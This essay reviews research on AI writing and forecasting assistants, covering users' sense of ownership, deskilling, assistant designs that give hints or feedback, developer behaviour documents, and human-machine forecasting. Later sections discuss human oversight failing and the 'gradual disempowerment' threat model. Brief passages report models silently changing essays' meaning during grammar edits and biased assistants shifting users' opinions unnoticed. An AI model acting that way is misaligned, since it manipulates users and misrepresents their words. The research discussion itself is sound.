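The evidence that people feel less attached to machine-assisted text comes mainly from small studies. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI coach. They rated their sense of ownership 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale when they used AI. They also found writing with AI easier, and the quality was about the same. But nobody wrote the proposal or the cover letter without AI, so part of the gap could arise because people feel less attached to those types of document than to an email.

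For half the participants, the assistant imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This restored about 0.4 points of their sense of ownership, even though it also led them to use more of the assistant's text.

*AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to advocacy, with only 46 participants. Everyone read two opposing articles and wrote an argumentative essay with AI help. In one group, the AI drew only on passages the writer had highlighted. The researchers had hoped this would give writers more control, but these writers reported less ownership (3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.8) and less autonomy (4.4 compared with 5.4). They seem to have highlighted passages to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles.

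On average, 92% of the words in their essays were the AI's, unchanged, compared with 71% in the other group. Even the people who felt more like authors had therefore written less than a third of their essays on average. The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so it cannot show how much of their sense of ownership either group lost by using AI.

*AnchoredAI* (2025) describes research in which participants felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but still named themselves as the authors. In a follow-up, participants were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI system. The same paper cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more invested in the result.

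Feeling that an argument is one's own is different from being able to defend it. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study felt in control while the assistant was steering them, so the feeling is an unreliable guide. A more direct test would be to have writers answer a critic without the text in front of them, but none of these experiments did this.

### A voice for people who struggle to write

Some people who hand over an argument could not have made it well alone. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for using AI in public debate. They point out that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill. Shift workers, working parents and people speaking a second language often go unheard. AI can translate for them, simplify technical documents and help them say what they mean.

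Röttger and colleagues' results give this argument some support. AI help raised apparent confidence by 18 points for the least confident-sounding writers and by less than 3 for the most confident-sounding. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that a writer seemed to be a native English speaker. For someone whose English leads officials to take them less seriously, this could be worth far more than practice at writing letters.

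The results for petitions are less encouraging. The tool made writing a petition much easier but did not bring more people to Change.org. Among 2,697 people whose first petition had received no comment within a month, those with access to the tool did no better with their second petition than those without it. But well-written petitions can also fail, and the tool might help a weak writer more with a letter to a landlord, who has to read it, than with a petition that competes for strangers' attention.

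AI writing help can also weaken a complaint. It made writers sound more hopeful and less angry, but a tenant whose ceiling has leaked for a year may have good reason to sound angry. People with limited English would probably find it hardest to notice that a draft had softened what they meant.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens take part in debate, not replace them in it. They argue that people reflect on their views when they have to justify them to others, and that this reflection is much of the point of debating. A shy speaker who uses AI to put her own reasons into good English still reflects on her views, but someone who asks AI for a letter opposing a cycle lane before having any reasons may not.

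### Finding reasons and answering objections

Each of these studies looked at only one text or a few. None followed people who had spent months letting machines argue for them and then tested how well they argued alone. Any claim about what such people would lose is therefore an inference from theories of what arguing is for.

Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that letting a machine search for reasons may do little harm. An assistant might raise points that people would have missed because of confirmation bias, and people are usually more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

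People usually judge other people's arguments more critically than their own, but they have to recognise the argument as someone else's. A suggestion that completes a writer's own sentence does not look like someone else's argument. Writers who accept text because it does not contradict them are judging it as leniently as people usually judge their own arguments. If this is right, they would read the same point more critically if it came from an opponent. Experiments so far have not made that comparison.

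People would probably lose more by handing over the replies to objections. Suppose the nurse who wants a new night rota sends the ward manager a proposal written by a chatbot, and the manager replies that it would leave nobody senior on duty on Sundays. If the nurse had to answer this herself, she would have to find a solution or change her mind. If she pastes the objection into the chatbot and forwards the result, the manager gets an answer, but the nurse may never consider whether the objection was right. If the manager uses a chatbot too, they can exchange good arguments without either of them having to think about one.

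In the Wason selection task, discussion helped because people gave up wrong answers they could not defend. A chatbot that always has a reply could prevent this. And if Evans is right that people also reason to make their own decisions, the nurse also loses a chance to notice the problem with Sundays while preparing her case.

Discussion also depends on people contributing different things, much as averaging forecasts depends on forecasters making different mistakes. AI-assisted petitions were more alike, and Röttger and colleagues' readers saw less variety among assisted writers on 22 of 29 measures. In the social media experiment, people with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone, although the assistants were instructed to take one side, which would have contributed to that.

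These results do not yet show that the public's arguments are becoming less varied. Some of the similarity between petitions may be stylistic, which does no harm if the reasons still differ. But similar wording can mislead people who use letters to judge public feeling. A councillor who receives two hundred polished letters about a bus route, all making the same points in the same tone, may take them for the work of one campaign and dismiss them more readily than two hundred clumsy notes that each describe a different missed appointment.

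## How assistants can be built to protect the user's own judgement

Most of the chatbots in these experiments gave a complete answer to anyone who asked for one. Designers can change that by limiting what the assistant gives, showing people how much they rely on it, or having them think before the answer appears. Researchers have tested these designs mainly on school mathematics and office writing, so their value for forecasting is partly a guess.

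### Hints instead of answers

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode limit how much of the answer the assistant gives. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, all three emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. A student who wants to factorise x² + 7x + 12 might have to work out which two numbers add to 7 and multiply to 12, whereas an ordinary chatbot would give the answer, (x + 3)(x + 4).

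The best evidence for this approach is Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey, in which ordinary ChatGPT lowered students' test scores but a tutor that gave hints did not.

Learning modes affect only people who choose to use them. A weaker limit that could apply to everyone is to give hints first and the complete answer only when the user explicitly asks for it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues built such an assistant for *Designing Against Deskilling*, using an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had to revise its instructions repeatedly, partly because the model tended to give complete answers without being asked.

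The extra step may discourage people from asking for answers. Of the participants who had only this assistant, 39% requested a complete answer at least once. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, 61% of the chatbot users said they had mainly asked for answers. The two experiments had different participants and different questions, and neither compared the two kinds of assistant directly.

### Showing people how much they rely on the machine

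Maier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would request fewer answers if they could see how much they were requesting. Keeping track of one's requests is part of *metacognition*, which means judging and steering one's own thinking, including knowing when one needs help. A fluent solution can make that need harder to recognise, because following someone else's working feels much like being able to solve the problem oneself.

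In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. A control group practised without AI. The other four groups practised with the assistant and received feedback, a points reward, both or neither (a 2×2 design).

After every practice problem, a language model read the chat and wrote three short notes on how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice in the problems ahead. The feedback also included a chart showing where the work fell between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". None of the notes included advice on how much help to request.

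In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they requested the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
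| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The researchers measured the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that had it with the two assistant groups that did not, and they express the effect as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so 1 means no difference. Feedback lowered the odds of requesting a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem unaided (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33).

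The changes in the table are smaller than these ratios suggest. When the groups are combined, people with feedback requested the complete answer to about one problem in nine and scored about 66% on the test, compared with one in six and about 60% without it. The odds ratios are further from 1 because they estimate the change for a given person, and people differed greatly, with most never requesting a complete answer.

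The results are also borderline. The researchers had committed in advance to one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and these gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would have put both slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

The points reward had no significant effect on requests for complete answers (odds ratio 0.66) or on test performance (odds ratio 0.76, towards worse performance). It seems to have discouraged people from using the assistant in general. The odds of requesting any help with a problem fell by about 60%, so people may have given up useful hints as well as answers.

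Feedback seems to have interrupted the habit of requesting complete answers. With feedback alone, 38% of people requested at least one, and 39% did with no intervention. But after requesting one, people with feedback requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their test scores or telling which of their answers were right, so it may have worked more by reminding them than by improving their self-knowledge.

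People who got feedback did about as well as people who had never had AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss. Even that is uncertain, because people who had only the assistant did not do significantly worse than people without AI. The confidence interval for that comparison, 0.42 to 1.51, is wide enough to include a sizeable loss or a gain. The test also came immediately after practice, so it can't show whether any benefit lasts.

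A forecasting assistant could tell an analyst that she had accepted 19 of its last 20 forecasts unchanged. A writing assistant could mark which reasons in a letter came from the writer. That might have helped the people in Bhat and colleagues' study, who felt in control while the assistant was choosing their topics.

### Thinking before the answer appears

Feedback comes after someone has relied on the machine. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tried to get people thinking at the start instead. They had 297 people write two persuasive briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about introducing hybrid work at a client's firm.

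For the first brief, about half the participants used an ordinary chat window beside a document. The others also had *scaffolds*, panels to fill in before the AI wrote a draft. In the first panel, they entered their message, the reader and the result they wanted. In the second, they made choices about analysis, structure and points to consider. Nobody had scaffolds for the second brief.

An AI model scored the briefs from 1 to 4 after the researchers had removed the formatting. The scaffolds raised the first brief's score by 0.09 points, and people who had used them scored 0.07 points higher on the second. Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs, gave people who had used the scaffolds a much larger advantage, about 0.44 points on each brief. But these raters saw the layout, and briefs written with scaffolds had more headings, so the raters may have been partly rewarding presentation.

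People who had used the scaffolds wrote clearer instructions to the AI for their second brief. But 37% of them still copied much of the task's wording into the chat, as did 44% of the other group, even though the writers of the best briefs could earn £20.

Three days later, 65% of people who had used the scaffolds could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used an ordinary chatbot. Only 159 people answered this follow-up, and the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 21, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

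The experiment suggests that planning helps people direct an AI system. It does not show that planning preserves their ability to write alone, because every participant had AI for both briefs. The researchers also did not preregister the study.

A stricter design keeps the AI out of the first stage. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another study they cite, people who started work without AI remembered the material better and thought about it more critically, provided they had enough time.

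But people can also learn from seeing a good answer first. The same paper describes people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort than people who searched the web or got feedback from human editors, yet later wrote better letters unaided. Beginners may not know what a good letter looks like, and they won't necessarily find out by struggling alone.

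### Two illustrations

The two cases below are invented, to illustrate how an assistant might ask people to think first.

Suppose a trainee at a shipping insurer wants to know whether a port strike will end by 1 May. Before giving a forecast, the assistant asks for her own estimate and her main reason. She says 80%, because the two sides have agreed a date for talks. The assistant then gives its forecast of 50% and explains that half of comparable strikes continued well beyond the first talks. She settles on 60%, and the assistant saves all three numbers.

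If the strike continues past 1 May, her first estimate gets a Brier score of 0.64, the machine's forecast gets 0.25 and her final forecast gets 0.36 (lower is better). One result is weak evidence, but a hundred would show whether her changes to the machine's forecasts help. If the machine averages 0.14 and her final forecasts average 0.16, she should defer to it more often. If her final forecasts average 0.12, she probably knows something that the machine's forecasts don't reflect. If she had seen the machine's forecast first, she would have no record of what she thought on her own.

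Asking for the trainee's estimate first could also backfire if she then uses the assistant to defend it, as some people seem to have done in Ming's small pilot study. The assistant should therefore explain why her estimate might be wrong, and should not ask her to justify it again.

Suppose a father asks an assistant for a letter persuading his daughter's school to keep its library open after lessons. The assistant first asks why he cares, who will read the letter and what objections they are likely to raise. He replies that his flat is too noisy for homework, that he counted eleven other children in the library on Tuesday, and that the head teacher will say there is no money for staff. The assistant drafts the letter from these points and marks any reason it has added. It leaves the objection about money for him to answer, and he realises that he doesn't know what the library costs. He might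 find out, or ask for two afternoons a week instead of five.

Some evidence supports having assistants start from the writer's own words. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI changed readers' impressions of the writer less when it worked from the writer's full paragraph. But writers can supply material to a machine instead of thinking, as those who highlighted passages in Qin and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Someone can also type three words into each box just to get a draft, without thinking much about what to say.

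### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced the current version of Anthropic's document in January and acknowledged that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and several other contributors, accepts reliance on Claude if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in programming, but someone who has said they want to improve might. The paper argues that trusting an AI system can be as healthy as trusting a doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as people's trust depends on how reliable the system is. This condition is demanding, given how often people in Shaw and Nave's experiments trusted a chatbot that was wrong.

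The constitution also tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that a model that nudges people towards an opinion in millions of conversations could make a whole society think more alike, whereas a person who does the same with friends affects only a few people.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be even-handed on politics by default, avoiding unsolicited opinions and making the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults. Claude is not lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, because both understand that the essay need not express Claude's view. The rules against manipulation therefore protect the user more directly than the people who will read what Claude writes for the user,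 although separate rules on harm still apply.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. By October 2025, OpenAI was aiming to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the tool as they needed (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant that gives instant answers to anyone who wants them would seem to meet that aim.

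OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. This version makes human agency one of five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", and the update adds default behaviours to support it. That sounds more like protecting an ability than giving customers what they ask for. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

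These documents state aims, so evidence of how models behave has to come from other sources. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude went along with users who handed over personal decisions, but these took place a month before Anthropic announced its current constitution, so they cannot show whether the new text has helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude and GPT models with expert persuaders, the models argued for one side of policy questions because the researchers had instructed them to. This does not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, but it shows that a model's default restraint protects people only if nobody instructs it to behave differently.

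A direct test of the aims would measure whether people who tell an assistant they want to improve can do more without it six months later.

### Is it paternalistic?

Many people asking a question just want the answer. An assistant should not make a plumber fixing a flooded kitchen guess which valve is faulty before telling him, and someone who dislikes writing letters may be happy never to get better at it. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against lecturing people, being condescending about their ability to make decisions, and asking more questions than a simple task needs.

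The designs differ in how much they interfere. Feedback restricts nobody because every answer stays available, though a note after every request could soon become tiresome. Scaffolds take more time. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, people spent 28 minutes on the first brief with scaffolds and 16 without. The extra 12 minutes may be worthwhile for a proposal that will affect a whole city's staff, but hardly for a routine memo.

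Asking what users would endorse on reflection works better when they have said what they want. Otherwise the assistant has to guess, and a single conversation may contain few clues. Users may also change their minds only after losing an ability they need. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to ask once whether the user wants to practise a skill, remember the answer and let them change it at any time.

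The objection is weakest where someone has taken on a duty to judge. An insurer can fairly require its trainees to record an estimate before seeing the machine's, because it is paying them to learn when to overrule the machine.

### Workarounds, weaker learners and commercial pressure

People can get round most limits. A student in a learning mode can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, and *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which students bypassed restrictions to get complete answers. The trainee could type 50% every time to reach the machine's forecast faster. Feedback has nothing to bypass, but people can ignore it. All these designs probably work best when people know they will later have to perform without the machine, as Maier and colleagues told their participants before they began practising.

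Limits may also do the most harm to the people who most need help. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites earlier research which found that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. In the fractions experiment, people with less confidence in their ability requested more complete answers and scored lower on the test. There was no sign that feedback worked less well for them, though the experiment might have missed a moderate difference. For a beginner who is completely stuck, a worked example followed by a similar problem to try alone may be better than another hint.

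Commercial pressure may be harder to overcome, because people often prefer designs that benefit them less. Participants with scaffolds wrote better briefs but rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave the riskier conversations a higher share of thumbs up. A company that trains its models on such ratings could unintentionally remove useful friction, and one that keeps the friction may lose customers to a rival whose assistant answers at once.

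Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance against people's real interests. They also describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success. These two aims need not conflict when the customer is a school or an employer, because it can judge an assistant by what its students or staff can later do without it. People choosing a chatbot for personal use rarely have such a measure, and will probably judge it by how quickly and pleasantly it answers.

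## What is left for people to do

Protecting a skill makes most sense if people will still need it. Writers on AI have suggested several jobs that people might keep even if machines forecast and argue better than they do, including choosing what matters, asking the questions and taking responsibility for decisions. Could a machine do each of these jobs as well as a person, and if so, would people lose anything by letting it?

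### Choosing what matters

In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide decisions into prediction and judgement. Prediction means estimating how likely each outcome is. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how good or bad each action would be in each outcome. In their example, knowing the chance of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella.

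Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella costs 1. For a woman in a new suit, getting wet costs 5. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so she should carry it. For a man in running clothes, getting wet costs 2. His expected cost is only 0.6, so he should leave it behind. They have the same forecast and should make different decisions. The rule is to carry the umbrella if

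chance of rain > cost of carrying it / cost of getting wet

The woman should carry her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, and the man should carry his whenever it is above 50%. If a better forecast put the chance at 40%, neither of them should change their mind.

A perfect forecast would make them behave alike, because both would carry an umbrella only on the days when it rained. They would need to know only that getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella, not how much worse. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), by the same economists, gives the example of a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent. If the bank is certain, it knows what to do, but otherwise it has to compare the cost of paying a thief with the cost of refusing an honest customer. With made-up costs of £200 and £10, it should refuse any payment with more than about a 5% chance of being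 fraudulent. If refusing an honest customer costs £100 on average, because some would close their accounts, the threshold rises to 33%.

In the economists' model, better prediction usually makes judgement more valuable. A forecast lets people act differently in each situation instead of always following one default, so it becomes worthwhile to work out what would be best in each. The exception is when judgement is so easy that people would have thought through every outcome anyway.

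Agrawal and colleagues write in their book that only humans can provide judgement, because only humans can express how much they value different outcomes. In their paper they assume this, and add that people can program a judgement into a machine once they have made it. They speculate that machines will handle common situations, where someone has already worked out the best action, and unpredictable ones, where a fixed default is the best anyone can do. People would handle the situations in between, which machines can predict but which are too rare for anyone to have decided in advance what to do. Engineers could then study those decisions and program some of them too.

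A machine can also predict what someone would prefer. An assistant with access to the woman's diary might work out that getting wet would be especially bad today because she has a job interview. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) goes further and argues that events are already disproving the claim that AI cannot show entrepreneurial judgement.

Little is lost if a machine decides whether someone should carry an umbrella, but much more could be lost if it decides whether they should move back home to look after a parent. People often discover what they care about by thinking such a decision through, so before they do, there may be no settled preference for the machine to predict.

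*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ability to set preferences does not obviously fade through lack of practice, whereas skill at checking a machine's work probably does. But biased writing assistants changed people's opinions in experiments, and most of those people did not think the suggestions were unbalanced. Someone could therefore go on making every choice while a machine influenced what they wanted.

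### Asking the question

Gardner argues that good questions will become valuable as good answers become easier to get. He gives the example of someone asking about terrorist attacks on 1 September 2001. On that date, the question itself would have drawn attention to a danger that few people were thinking about. By 15 September everyone was asking the same question, so only the answer mattered.

He also describes how Philips, which makes MRI scanners, dealt with blurry scans. The company also had anthropologists study patients and staff and ask naive questions, although the problem looked like one for engineers. They learned that many patients were frightened, which makes people tense their muscles and struggle to keep still. Philips experimented with calming lights, sounds and pictures, and the scans became sharper. A perfect forecast of a new scanner's performance would not have led Philips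 to this solution.

Machines already generate questions, although Gardner assumes that AI answers only the ones people give it. Good Judgment has every reason to stress what people contribute, yet it says it uses AI at every stage "from question generation to report writing". Forecasting contests score only the answers, so they can't show whether machines are worse than people at asking questions.

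Choosing which questions deserve attention may be harder than generating them, though. On 1 September 2001, a machine could have listed a thousand possible dangers, including a terrorist attack, and someone would still have had to decide which ones to take seriously. That decision depends on how bad each danger would be as well as how likely it is, so it requires judgement in the economists' sense. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers for a similar reason. At a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute likewise said that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about.

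A reader who commented on Gardner's essay doubts that better forecasts will make much difference. Before Covid, people repeatedly warned of a pandemic, and critics accused governments that prepared for one of wasting money. The reader also asks what anyone would do differently if the chance of an American civil war were 3.14% instead of 2.78%. The umbrella rule supports this second point, since a more precise forecast should change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. In the pandemic example, people had a warning and gave it too little weight, and a better forecast might not have changed that.

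The warning would have been just as useful if a machine had generated the question about terrorism first. People therefore have less reason to keep the job of coming up with questions for its own sake than to keep deciding which questions matter.

### Deciding, and answering for the decision

At the same conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said, "I want predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision". From there, she wants a person to judge and take responsibility before anyone acts.

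Kayyem measures success in a disaster by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths counts as a success if there could have been 100,000. Suppose a machine predicts a 15% chance that a hurricane will hit a city. An evacuation would save thousands of lives if the hurricane hit, but moving hospital patients would probably kill a few people either way. A machine could weigh these deaths by a consistent rule, and might do so better than an exhausted official.

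Even so, something might be lost if machines decided evenly balanced court cases. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in such cases the law professor Eric Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Accuracy gives little reason to prefer a machine when a case is that close. People could argue about a machine's ruling too, but a human judge has to defend the ruling and, unlike the machine, has a reputation to lose.

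The objection is that people cannot meaningfully be responsible for a machine's decision if they cannot tell whether it is right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that real human control requires a system to respond to human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could have influenced it. An official who approves whatever the system recommends does not provide this control and is mainly there to take the blame.

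People often seem to struggle to oversee machines. According to Margondai and colleagues, Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people largely could not do what the policies asked. Such policies can make a flawed system look safe. Margondai and colleagues also describe a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were misled less, but their accuracy still fell. Programmers also take risky shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers often trust an AI agent's plan as a guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

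However, people can be responsible for work they could not check in detail. A transport minister can answer for a bridge she could not have designed, because she chose the engineers and could have demanded more tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people *in* the loop, who approve each decision, from people *on* the loop, who step in when something looks wrong, and people *over* the loop, who set the aims and review overall results. The official in the hurricane example could work over the loop by holding a public debate beforehand and setting a rule that lets the machine start an evacuation once the risk reaches, say, 10%. Kayyem would presumably object, because nobody would make a fresh judgement before the evacuation began. But the official would have more real control than if she approved a recommendation at three in the morning without understanding it.

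Organisations can also test their checkers by planting known errors and counting how many the checkers catch, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. Suppose a benefits office adds 20 wrong recommendations to the 2,000 that an officer reviews each month, and she catches 4. She probably misses about four-fifths of similar errors, and the office can use the formula given earlier to work out whether her checking is worthwhile. She may do better if the office includes wrong answers in her training, tells her about the machine's limits and assures her that overruling it will not hurt her career.

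### Working alongside machines

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this recommendation, but the benefit of averaging human and AI forecasts gives it some support.

Suppose a machine's estimates are typically wrong by *m* and a person's by *h*, neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. Giving the person some weight in a combined estimate improves on the machine alone only if

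r < m / h

If a person and a machine are equally accurate, combining their forecasts improves accuracy unless both always make the same errors. The best people and machines are now about equally accurate at forecasting, so combining their forecasts should help.

The benefit of combining the two predictions shrinks quickly once the machine is ahead. If the machine is typically wrong by 10 and the person by 20, *m*/*h* is 0.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best combination gives the person about a tenth of the weight and reduces the typical error from 10 to 9.8. A plain average increases it to 12.4. If the correlation is above 0.5, the person should get no weight.

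People who have the final say often give their own judgement too much weight. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised by Margondai and colleagues, people working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems were older and simpler than today's, but a study with GPT-4 found a similar result. Doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without the model and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%.

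The evidence on forecasting is thinner. In Ming's pilot study, the few people who beat the average model were those who reasoned back and forth with the AI. They tended to explore what might intervene or what the market could be missing, and left the parts with plenty of data to the AI. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among those with AI. People who were better at seeing other points of view did somewhat better with AI (a correlation of −0.32 with error), although this could easily be chance in a study of 42 people that tested several traits. According to Ming, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that people with AI did worse than the AI alone in a tournament about business ventures.

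Results are better when people and machines answer separately and someone else combines the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts on groups of 2 to 16. Mixed groups beat both all-human and all-machine groups, because people's answers were more varied and the models' were more accurate. Alur and colleagues' blend of machine forecasts and market prices also beat either alone, and those prices largely reflected human opinion. Such blends will be weaker evidence for the value of human forecasters as bots do more of the trading.

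Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, expects people to stay useful where data is sparse and circumstances are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". But people can learn only from the past too. The company says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. If machines become more accurate than people, human forecasts will deserve less and less weight, even if they are as good as ever.

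### Speaking for oneself

A machine can word a promise, an apology or a witness statement better than most people, but the listener also wants something from the person who gives it.

Suppose a father promises his daughter that he will come to her concert, in a message his AI assistant wrote. If he has read it and means it, the promise is as good as one he wrote himself. Similarly, a contract drafted by a lawyer binds a client who could not have written it. But if the assistant sends the message without telling him, his daughter has only a machine's prediction of what he will do.

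A chatbot can more easily spoil an apology, because an apology should show that the person understands what they did. If a man forgets to collect his sister from hospital, a chatbot might write that he is sorry she had to sit there wondering whether anyone was coming. If that had never occurred to him, the message makes him seem more sympathetic than he was. But reading the draft might make him think about her wait for the first time. He would then mean the words, as people do when they choose a greetings card.

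Apologies that are easy to produce may also devalue sincere ones. If anyone can produce a moving apology in seconds, readers can no longer tell when one took all evening to write. People might then care more about things that are harder to fake, such as turning up in person or paying for the damage.

Testimony could lose the most value through AI help. A witness's statement that a lorry went through a red light is valuable because the witness saw it. An AI assistant can translate the statement without reducing its value. But if it changes "I think it was red" to "it was red", the court no longer knows how sure the witness was. This is a realistic danger. AI help made people sound more confident in an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, and Leibo and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

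These arguments rest on examples, and there is little evidence about how people react. Sharma and colleagues found users who seemed to have sent complete scripts word for word in personal matters, and some of them later said the message did not sound like them. This suggests that senders sometimes feel the loss too. The loss would remain however well machines wrote, because a machine would still not be the person who broke the promise or saw the lorry.

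### Roles that survive in name only

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could keep their formal roles and still lose control of society. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have a reason to educate them. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

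If machines do the work and the policing, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens.

People could lose influence over decisions without any machine seizing power. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to companies that don't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

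In the milder version of the outcome, elections continue and politicians still pass laws, but they rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and even explain existing law. Oversight boards need more AI to understand the systems they oversee. People could still choose aims, ask questions and sign decisions, but doing so would make little difference. In the extreme version, people can no longer secure basic necessities.

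*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a related argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), in which people delegate more because they are slow, lose ability as a result and become unable to resist. The paper also questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to be the starting point for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Sahoo's argument depends on deskilling, for which the evidence is mixed, but Kulveit and colleagues' does not, because even highly skilled people could lose influence if nobody needed their work.

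In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson replies that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. He adds that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever machines earn. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough that they could probably agree to prevent it.

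Davidson also doubts that handing over decisions is necessarily bad. He argues that an AI that shared people's aims might make much better decisions than selfish and closed-minded humans, and compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Because the change would be gradual, he expects people to have time to understand the problems and respond.

The first reply gives little reassurance to someone with no capital or political office, who would lose influence whether it went to machines or to a few hundred people. The second is stronger, because people might reasonably accept less control in return for much better government. But they would need to know that the machines share their aims, and they would be relying partly on machines to find out.

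One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that people might lose out even if everyone had a loyal AI representative. For example, if local governments in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might only find more sophisticated ways to threaten one another. The commenter is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

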